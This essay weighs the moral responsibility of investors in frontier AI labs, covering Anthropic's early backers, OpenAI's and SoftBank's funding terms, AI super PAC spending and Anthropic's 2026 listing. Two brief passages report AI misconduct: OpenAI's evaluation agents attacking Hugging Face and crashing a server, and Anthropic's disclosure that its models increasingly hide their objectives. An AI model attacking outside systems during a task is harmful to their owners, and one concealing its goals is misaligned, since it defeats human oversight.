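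Labs that raised money before ChatGPT's release are a fairer comparison. Adept, which a former OpenAI vice-president co-founded, raised $65 million from venture firms in April 2022, equal to 52 percent of Anthropic's first round. Covariant, a robotics company started by former OpenAI researchers, raised $80 million in July 2021, equal to 65 percent, though it already had robots working in warehouses. These deals suggest that venture firms might have funded a good part of Anthropic's first round, especially as Amodei's team had built GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day. But they aren't evidence that anyone was ready to replace FTX's $500 million.

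People who were there remember a harder search for funding than Tallinn describes. In 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), Midha, an early investor, says that 21 of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down. Many asked what GPT-3 was, and the founders cut their target from $500 million to about $100 million, according to Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic*. Midha has an interest in saying that other investors missed the opportunity, but Daniela Amodei also recalls that investors did not see AI as "supersexy" in 2021, in QOSHE's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026).

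Even 21 refusals don't prove the company would have failed, because it needed only one or two firms to agree. Tallinn says the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, and preferred investors who would not bring a profit motive into the company's early strategy. That is hard to reconcile with Midha's 22 introductions, unless the founders were willing to take venture money but hoped to avoid depending on it.

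The evidence gives Tallinn a partial defence. Without the worried investors, Anthropic would probably still have existed, but with less money for its first year or two. Bankman-Fried would have had the weakest case for saying that someone else would have invested in his place, because few investors could have put half a billion dollars into a company of 40 people without a product. He was later convicted of defrauding the customers of the exchange that had made him rich.

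Worried investors also brought patience. Anthropic had a working chatbot about half a year before ChatGPT came out and didn't release it. Venture firms that needed a return might have pressed for a launch, which could have started the race in the summer of 2022 rather than that November. Nobody can show that this pressure would have worked, and OpenAI ended the delay anyway by releasing ChatGPT. Still, the founders held back during those months, as the investors had hoped, and Tallinn and Moskovitz deserve some credit if their money made that easier.

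### Legitimacy

Remmelt Ellen, who organises training programmes in AI safety, put a different objection to Tallinn. Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway, but argued that investment from people worried about AI looked like an endorsement, which venture firms could not provide. The investment also made public criticism of the company socially harder afterwards. If the people who feared AI had instead refused together to help start another lab, Anthropic might have lost much of its support.

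The argument that other investors could have replaced Tallinn is a poor answer to this objection, because a venture firm's money buys the same chips as his, but a worried engineer wouldn't take it as a sign that the company is safe to join. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, though she attributes this to the company's founding mission. Many would already have known and trusted the founders. Tallinn thought it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped with early recruiting, but he wasn't sure.

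Ellen also admitted that a boycott would have alienated the founders and deprived the safety community of its influence over them, along with any financial gains. That influence was worth something in 2022, when Anthropic held Claude back, but it looks less valuable now. More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the lab most likely to "get everyone killed". Anthropic replies that it has tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

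Ellen suggested that an investor with specific worries about a start-up should publish them before investing. Engineers could then weigh the warning along with the endorsement, and the founders would know what their backer was watching for. Tallinn agreed that investing sends a signal. This had made him hesitate in 2021, when he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. But he wrote that a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him.

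That answer is honest, but Tallinn compares the wrong options. He could also have invested and published his doubts at the same time, as Ellen proposed. If founders really have no trouble finding money, he would have risked little by doing so. If Anthropic had then refused his investment, he would have learned that it wanted his name more than his advice.

### Judging a policy instead of a single investment

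Tallinn conceded that the criticism was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of how to choose when other people may be reasoning in the same way.

Under the more familiar causal decision theory, people should consider only what their own act will cause. Under FDT, they should treat their choice as the result of a way of thinking, and pick the result that would be best if everyone who thinks that way reached it too. The standard example is a program that must decide whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Each copy gains by cheating if the other's choice is fixed. But both copies will make the same choice, so they do better if both cooperate.

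Suppose ten worried investors are each considering a tenth of a funding round. If one refuses, the other nine make up the difference and the lab loses no time, but if all ten refuse, the lab waits six months for venture money. Under causal decision theory, each investor should conclude that refusing achieves nothing. Under functional decision theory, each should count the full six-month delay as a result of refusing, provided all ten think alike. If only two think alike, the other eight can still fill the round, and both theories lead to the same choice.

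So the concession depends on how many other people Tallinn's decision is linked to. He pointed out that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed roughly the same policy as he had.

Dai declined this help, although he devised updateless decision theory, from which FDT partly descends. He wrote that he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and relied mostly on other things, including ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that there are hardly any links of the required kind between people. People don't follow tidy decision procedures, and they differ in their tolerance of risk, moral intuitions and trust in others. The group whose choices are tied to one person's in this way may therefore contain little more than copies of that person in other possible universes.

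Tallinn answered that he had used the term loosely, to mean thinking about what policy would suit people like himself. He added that he and Dai plausibly belonged to the same group. Their history suggests otherwise, because they received the same invitation and took the same danger seriously but made opposite decisions.

Moskovitz's similar choice doesn't support the FDT argument either, because a simpler explanation is that these investors knew one another and listened to the same advisers. Ellen wrote that Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, had advised Moskovitz to invest. If Tallinn's decision to lead the round encouraged others to join, he bears some ordinary causal responsibility for their investments.

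Critics can also make this argument without any special decision theory. Most people accept that it is unfair to make an exception of oneself, and will ask what would happen if everyone in their position did the same. A visitor who takes one stone from an ancient ruin does almost no damage, but can't defend a rule that lets every visitor take one. Similarly, on Kutz's account of complicity, investors who knowingly join the same round to launch a company are acting together, so each has to defend what the group did, even if the others could have launched the company without him.

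This doesn't prove the shared policy was wrong. A group of worried investors might reasonably have concluded that a seventh serious AI lab, run by careful people, was better than leaving those people at OpenAI or pushing them to seek money from venture firms. But the investors would have had to defend the extra competition as well as each investor's share of it. They couldn't defend the policy by saying that someone else would have paid, because the policy covered most of the people who did pay.

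### What happened to FTX's shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The managers of the bankrupt company had to raise as much as they could for its creditors. Huxiu reports that they sold the Anthropic stake in two lots for about $1.336 billion, a profit of more than $800 million. The largest buyer in the first sale was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund.

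Nobody in that process had a duty to ask whether the buyers cared about AI safety. Tallinn had hoped to displace investors who don't care about it, but an investor does that only while he holds the shares. If he goes bankrupt, dies or needs the cash, the next owner may have no interest in his reasons for buying. A company can restrict transfers, and it can issue shares without votes, as Anthropic did for FTX. The lack of votes kept the new owners from gaining any formal control, but it would also have kept a careful owner from slowing the company down.

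The sale also weakened the argument that gains from AI will pay for making it safe, because Bankman-Fried's creditors had first claim on the proceeds, ahead of any giving he had planned. It did not affect the models his money had helped Anthropic develop. Huxiu roughly calculated that the stake would have been worth more than $30 billion at the price range for Anthropic's listing in November 2026.

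### Moskovitz asks the labs to slow down

Anthropic began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, after raising more than $80 billion. That day the New York Times published a statement from Moskovitz, which Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. He thought AI was moving too fast, and that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, should slow down and stop racing. He and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from selling it.

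In October 2025, Dustin Moskovitz was an observer on Anthropic's board, with access to meetings but no vote. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he described a "super real tension" between building capabilities and making AI safe. He said that even research into how models work can make them stronger, and that he didn't feel he had resolved the problem. He also distanced himself from people who wanted a pause.

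The statement is some evidence of his aim, though it can't change what his money did in 2021 or what he could have foreseen then. There are good reasons to believe him, since he had funded AI safety work for years and had apparently understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that aim makes him less complicit, though he still contributed to the company that raced.

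What Moskovitz knew in 2021 is harder to judge. He told Stratechery that the danger of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, was that it sped up the race, and he called it "the starting gun". Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and then GPT-3, so Moskovitz backed a team that, by his later account, had already started a race. He also recalled thinking in those years that such models would never get very far. That would make him less to blame for failing to foresee the speed-up, but it doesn't explain why he thought a new safety-minded lab was worth funding.

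If he did invest on the understanding that Anthropic would stay behind, that excuse weakened when Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024 and he could see that it hadn't. An observer must keep board discussions confidential, but he could have said publicly that the company was no longer doing what he thought he had paid for. By the time he made his statement, Anthropic didn't need his money. It had also joined OpenAI that September in pledging to slow development, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, so he was asking for something both labs had already said they favoured.

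In his published statements, Moskovitz explains why he invested but doesn't say whether he now thinks it was a mistake. This falls short of the self-scrutiny that Kutz asks for. A fuller account of what Amodei told him and what he said in the boardroom when Anthropic changed course would help other funders more than a general call to slow down.

The statement does at least withdraw the endorsement that came with the money. An engineer choosing an employer in 2026 knows that one of Anthropic's first backers thinks it is going too fast, but anyone who joined in 2021 because people like Moskovitz trusted the company had to decide without that warning.

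## Venture firms and SoftBank: conditions attached to the money

Anthropic's first investors hoped it would be cautious, but nobody has shown that they wrote this into a contract. The main condition OpenAI's later investors attached to their money was that OpenAI become a company that could pay them more. By 2024 many investors wanted to fund the leading labs, so each could say that someone else would have provided the money if they hadn't. That doesn't excuse the terms they attached or the political campaigns some of them funded.

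### OpenAI's 2024 round

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital and Tiger Global, at a valuation of $157 billion. It asked them not to fund five other companies, according to Hu, Tong and Cai's *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence were rival labs, while Perplexity and Glean sold AI search tools. The request wasn't legally binding and didn't cover investments already made. Most venture firms avoid backing direct competitors, but it was unusual for a company to give investors a list of names.

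If the investors had complied and the rivals had run short of money, the race would have had fewer competitors, which some worried people might welcome. But the winner would have been the lab whose shares investors most wanted, not necessarily the most careful one. The request also affected investors' incentives. An investor with stakes in three labs has some reason to want all three to be careful, because an accident at one could damage the others, while an investor with a stake in only one gains whenever that lab gets ahead. The request can't have limited Anthropic's funding much, since Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed two years later.

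OpenAI also promised the investors that they could withdraw their money if it failed to become a for-profit company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached*. PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* gives the deadline as two years. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* describes the new form as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

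This promise meant that it could be expensive for OpenAI's non-profit board to act independently. The directors were supposed to approve a new structure only if it served the charity's mission. If they refused, OpenAI might have to repay $6.6 billion, nearly twice its 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, after spending much of it on computing power. OpenAI's leaders bear most of the responsibility for accepting the terms, but the investors share some of it because they knew that a charity controlled the company.

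The valuation added pressure to sell more. It was about 42 times OpenAI's annual revenue, which makes sense only if revenue grows very quickly, and OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. Missing a projection doesn't breach a contract, but it makes the next funding round harder to raise.

### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank made a much larger conditional commitment in March 2025. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives these terms:

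| Payment | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | Up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

SoftBank gave OpenAI until the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, to change its "economic waterfall", the rules for dividing profits between investors and the non-profit. The 2024 investors had given it until about October 2026.

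SoftBank planned to pass up to $10 billion of the investment to other investors, which explains why press accounts of the penalty differ. PYMNTS reported that half the round depended on restructuring. NBC Philadelphia reported that SoftBank's share would fall from $30 billion to $20 billion, while the other investors would still pay $10 billion. OpenAI therefore could have lost between $10 billion and $20 billion, or roughly three to five times its 2024 revenue.

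SoftBank's published condition concerned who got the profits and didn't require the non-profit to give up control. But the cap on investors' profits had also been a modest safety measure, because it limited what they could gain from a reckless gamble. Suppose investors have put $1 billion into a lab and their return is capped at $10 billion. A cautious plan is certain to make their stake worth $10 billion. A reckless plan has a 20 percent chance of making it worth $100 billion and otherwise bankrupts the lab. On average, the reckless plan is worth $2 billion to them with the cap (0.2 × $10 billion) and $20 billion without it (0.2 × $100 billion), so they prefer the cautious plan only if the cap is in place.

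OpenAI's profit caps were so high that they would have mattered only if the company had become extraordinarily successful. In that case, its technology would also have been at its most powerful and a gamble would have been most dangerous, so removing the caps was a real loss.

The deadline gave more bargaining power to Microsoft and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and used their position to obtain promises about safety. SoftBank probably didn't intend to help the regulators, but its deadline gave OpenAI good reason to settle with them before the end of the year.

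SoftBank can't describe faster AI as an unwanted side effect of its investment, because its stated mission is to "realize Artificial Super Intelligence" for the advancement of humanity. It chose OpenAI as the partner closest to AGI. When it finished paying in December 2025, Altman said in SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) that SoftBank's scale would "help us move faster". If the race is wrong, SoftBank's complicity is worse on Lepora and Goodin's account because it shared the race's purpose. SoftBank would answer that it has done nothing wrong because superintelligence will benefit everyone.

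Other investors put in $11 billion, slightly more than planned, so OpenAI could probably have replaced any one of them. SoftBank's $30 billion would have been much harder to replace. SoftBank expected to borrow most of its first payment from banks, which suggests even it found the sum large. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its stake to about 13 percent, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

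### What the restructuring kept

The restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 kept the non-profit's oversight of the business, which its first plan would have ended. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board.

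The non-profit also received shares, which *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued at about $130 billion. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the conversion, called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to the charity's mission.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for two delays to model releases and had caused others by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's promises and found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any staff of its own. Kolter was still the one director who sat only on the non-profit's board, and two new directors ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

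The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harder test. On 27 June 2026, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The episode shows that a committee with the power to stop a release may have little control over what happens before one, but it doesn't prove that pressure from investors caused the haste.

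The non-profit kept control and SoftBank still paid in full, so SoftBank deserves less blame than it would if its money had ended that control. But the attorneys general insisted that the non-profit keep control, and there is no public sign that SoftBank or any other investor did.

### Paying to keep the rules light

Some investors have also tried to influence the laws that every lab must follow. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million and set out to defeat candidates who favoured stricter AI rules, as Moore reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (2025).

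Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, have each given $25 million to a super PAC network, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The network favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is another of its largest donors, but he told staff in autumn 2026 that he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

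Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in a June 2026 congressional primary. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

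The network then became more cautious. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest bet on such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Sledge also found Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

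Andreessen has given moral reasons for opposing strict rules. In his 2023 essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argued that people would die if AI were slowed, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is a form of murder. In another essay that year, he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. A venture investor profits if these arguments succeed, but that doesn't make them wrong.

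The argument about lives is strong if rules cause long delays and do little for safety. Suppose a rule delays AI by six months and 500,000 people die as a result. With about 8 billion people alive, the rule would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 16,000. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent would accept the delay for even a tiny improvement in safety, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that the rule wouldn't reduce it, would reject the delay. Both should agree that a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents is unlikely to delay AI by six months.

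The strength of the argument about China also depends on how much a rule would slow American labs. It is a reasonable objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, but a weak one to reporting requirements. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow fifty different state laws. Leading the Future wants a light national law, but a strict one would also solve that problem.

Investors who fund this spending can't also plead that no lab can slow down alone. Laws that bind all the labs are the obvious solution to that problem, at least within one country, and these investors are paying to defeat them. Andreessen can avoid the contradiction by saying that he wants AI to go faster, but then he has to defend that goal.

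The political money has probably changed little so far. Bores thinks it drew attention to AI, and Altman has said that AI money in politics clearly isn't working. It may still have deterred some legislators from proposing rules, but that would be hard to detect.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies and leading figures, including Anthropic, Andreessen and Horowitz. It argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters, who also have to live with the results. This objection applies even to donors that support stricter rules, as Anthropic does.

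### What investors should check

The main international standard for investors' conduct is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles aren't legally binding. Under them, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, and try to prevent harms directly linked to them through a business partner. Companies should also carry out due diligence, which means looking for such harms before and during an investment, acting on what they find and accounting for it publicly.

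An investor with a small passive stake may only be linked to a lab's harms, but one whose terms push the lab to cut corners may be contributing to them and would have to do more under the principles. Under the same principles, investors should use whatever influence they have, and a condition on $20 billion gives an investor a lot of influence.

Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre checked how well venture investors met this standard in 2023. They chose the ten funds that had invested most in generative AI companies and the two most active start-up accelerators. They read each firm's public policies, then wrote to its senior lawyers or partners about the findings. The firms included Andreessen Horowitz, Tiger Global and Founders Fund, which was DeepMind's largest early investor.

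Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) reported that, of the twelve firms it examined, only three mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology and one said it checked for human rights problems before investing. One gave the companies it funded help with responsible technology, and Amnesty International USA's *Silicon Shadows* adds that two more were preparing to do so.

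The survey is three years old, and it measured what firms said about their policies, which may differ from what they did. It also focused on harms such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. A firm could check carefully for these and still push a lab to release a dangerous model early. But a firm that doesn't look for well-known harms is unlikely to look for less familiar ones, and it can't use its ignorance as an excuse if a simple check would have revealed the problem.

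### The duty to clients

Venture firms can reply that the money belongs to their limited partners, the outside investors in their funds, and that they owe those clients a good return. This is a serious argument. A pension fund investing retired teachers' savings hasn't agreed to accept lower returns because of a manager's private moral doubts, and a manager who secretly turned down profitable investments for that reason would be breaking a promise.

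But clients can't give a manager permission that they don't have themselves. If it would be wrong for the teachers to pay a lab to take reckless risks with other people's lives, it would also be wrong for a manager to do it for them. The teachers also own shares in other companies and live in the same world as everyone else, so a serious AI accident could hurt them far more than the fund's earnings help them.

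A fund manager also helps write the promise it makes to clients. A firm raising a new fund can announce that it will check for serious harms and ask labs for safety terms, and clients who dislike this can invest elsewhere. An existing fund has less freedom, but a duty to seek returns rarely forbids cheap precautions. SoftBank, which owes a similar duty to its own shareholders, made as much as $20 billion in funding conditional on a change in who received OpenAI's profits. It could also have asked OpenAI to give its safety committee a few full-time staff, which would have cost too little to affect SoftBank's return.

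Investors' duty to their clients is weakest as a defence of political spending. Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Leading the Future in their own names, and a duty to manage clients' money well doesn't oblige anyone to donate $25 million to a political campaign. They can defend those gifts only by showing that the rules they oppose would do more harm than good.

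## Anthropic's stock market listing and investors without votes

Unlike SoftBank, which could attach a condition to $20 billion of its money, the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 had to accept terms that gave them almost no say over what the company does. They also had more warning than any earlier funder of a frontier lab. Anthropic told them in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, that its technology could threaten humanity.

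### What the buyers paid for

Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. The listing was the largest ever and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total raised in the public offering to $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026).

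Nearly all of this money went to the company, because existing shareholders sold only about 2 percent of the shares in the public offering.

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of the private sale and only paid it sooner, so that money was not extra funding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated in October that Anthropic had $131 billion of cash on hand, while Zinner counts $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following twelve months. The listing therefore probably won't speed Anthropic up much in the next year. It matters more after that, because the company's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

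EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that Anthropic's preliminary filing planned a sale of 801 million of its own shares at $70 to $78 each. The company sold 956 million at $83, not counting the extra shares the banks took. It received $79 billion, compared with the $59 billion it would have received under the earlier plan at the middle of the price range. Strong demand was presumably the reason, so the buyers together brought the company about $20 billion more, although any one of them could have stayed out without changing the result.

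### Who decides

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and most of them separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
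| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote fills the other three board seats, so the founders' single Class F share decides all three. They will keep this control even if they give away most of their own shares, as they have pledged to do. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The one exception is that the founders' share follows the public's vote if most of the founders can't agree.

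Venture investors also lost influence. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected their own director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

The trust exists to keep Anthropic to its mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They elect a majority of the board and can stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But the directors they elect rely on the executives for information, as OpenAI's directors did. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve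 and a Harvard physicist.

### Amazon, Google and the chip makers

The preliminary filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts the stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 percent. Neither company gets ordinary votes for its stake, but both have other ways to influence Anthropic.

Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic grew along with their sales to it. Google invested about $300 million in early 2023, when Anthropic agreed to use its cloud. Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September and became Anthropic's main cloud supplier, then promised another $4 billion in November 2024, when Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main partner for training models. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply up to a million of its own AI chips. Amazon's commitments have since reached as much as $33 billion, according to Augment's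 *Anthropic's S-1*.

Some of Anthropic's funding depends on its growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out, and that Amazon's payments depend on computing capacity. Broadcom, a shareholder, also rents chips to Anthropic and will lend to it by accepting up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of rent.

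These terms resemble the revenue goal that Altman said Microsoft had set for OpenAI, and they put similar pressure on Anthropic even though the investors have no vote. Anthropic also earned 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces. Zinner cautions that the contracts don't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic. Still, Amazon and Google can't plausibly call themselves passive owners, and having no vote does little to reduce their responsibility.

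### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic's need for capital had already changed whose money it would accept. In 2024, according to CNBC, it ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds as a buyer of FTX's stake. In a July 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that taking Middle Eastern investment would probably enrich "dictators" and said he wasn't happy about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He still opposed building large training centres there. He wanted investors who would receive a return but no control, though he recognised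 that the hope of further investment could give them some influence anyway. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined another in February 2026.

Non-voting or purely financial investment is a reasonable answer to the fear that an authoritarian government will direct the lab, but not to the fear that the lab will come to depend on that government's money. The memo also shows how far the argument for staying at the frontier can be extended. If a careful lab must keep up with its rivals, and keeping up costs more each year, the same argument supports taking money from each new source, including ones the lab previously refused.

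### What the buyers had read

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Anthropic also told investors that its models write much of its code, increasingly do its safety research, and have become better at hiding their objectives. It said that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

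Buyers also learned that safety might reduce their profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that the company must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A shareholder therefore has little ground to complain if Anthropic delays a profitable model because it is dangerous. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company played down both the danger and the costs it would accept to reduce that danger. He reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will adopt most of its proposals for slowing AI only if its rivals do too.

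Buyers had reason to take the worst warning seriously because Anthropic's chief executive and head of alignment have repeated it in public and given a numerical estimate of the risk, which leaders of few companies do. A buyer could still say that nobody takes such warnings literally, since companies list every conceivable misfortune to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list ran to nearly 70,000 words. But the warning also made headlines weeks before the sale, so even buyers who never opened the prospectus should have known about it.

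A buyer can therefore no longer claim ignorance of the danger, and needs some other justification for buying. Buying wasn't necessarily wrong, because someone can know that a technology is dangerous and still reasonably believe that this company makes it less so. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presented the listing itself as a step towards reducing the risks.

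The disclosure also gives investors a choice about risk that it can't give bystanders. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Ortutay, praised the rules that let people see the risks before they offer their "hard-earned money". An informed investor can accept the risk of losing that money, but can't accept a risk of death on behalf of strangers. Much of the warning also described disasters by the harm they would do to Anthropic's business.

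Even small buyers might owe a justification for their purchase. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the sale raised the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. A $150,000 purchase was about one 800,000th of the nearly $120 billion that investors paid, so its proportional share would be about one death. If another investor would have bought the same shares, the purchase made almost no difference, and if the money makes Anthropic's rivals more careful, the sale may have saved lives instead. But with so many lives involved, a buyer can't assume that a small part in the outcome is too small to matter.

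Some people now own part of Anthropic without having chosen to, because pension and index funds buy shares on their behalf. Many of these savers will never see a prospectus. Savers in these funds have a much better excuse for owning the shares than someone who ordered them in the listing.

### Paying for a project one cannot stop

People are usually less to blame for outcomes they could not control. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model in 2028, a holder of a hundred Class A shares will have had no chance to prevent the release, but a director who approved it will share responsibility for it.

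Lack of control is a weaker excuse for people who gave it up knowingly. A drunk driver can't steer properly when he crashes, but we blame him because he could have decided not to drink. Philosophers call this "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier choice. The buyers of Anthropic's shares had full control over whether to buy, and the company had told them they would have almost no control afterwards. On this view, lack of a vote makes the decision to buy more serious, because buyers can't correct a mistake later by outvoting management.

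Yet giving investors votes might make the company more dangerous. Investors in OpenAI mostly used their bargaining power to get larger returns, and most shareholders of a listed company probably want growth. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how Anthropic has insulated itself from such pressure. A worried investor who wants a vote might still prefer that other shareholders not have one.

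So investing in a lab that shareholders can't control may be no worse than investing in one they can, if the founders and the trust are more careful than the shareholders would be. Buyers have to judge this before they invest, and they should have more confidence in the founders and the trust than they would need if they could vote to replace them. A buyer who only wanted a return and gave no thought to who would run the company can't defend the purchase by citing its safeguards, because they played no part in the decision.

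### The critics and the case for the frontier

The day before trading began, a group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," they wrote. They accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while racing to build self-improving AI, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

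The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Some want development to stop, while another, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants it to go as fast as possible. Their agreement on the statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic's branding is widespread, but weaker evidence that funding the company is wrong because it speeds up AI, since some signatories would welcome the speed.

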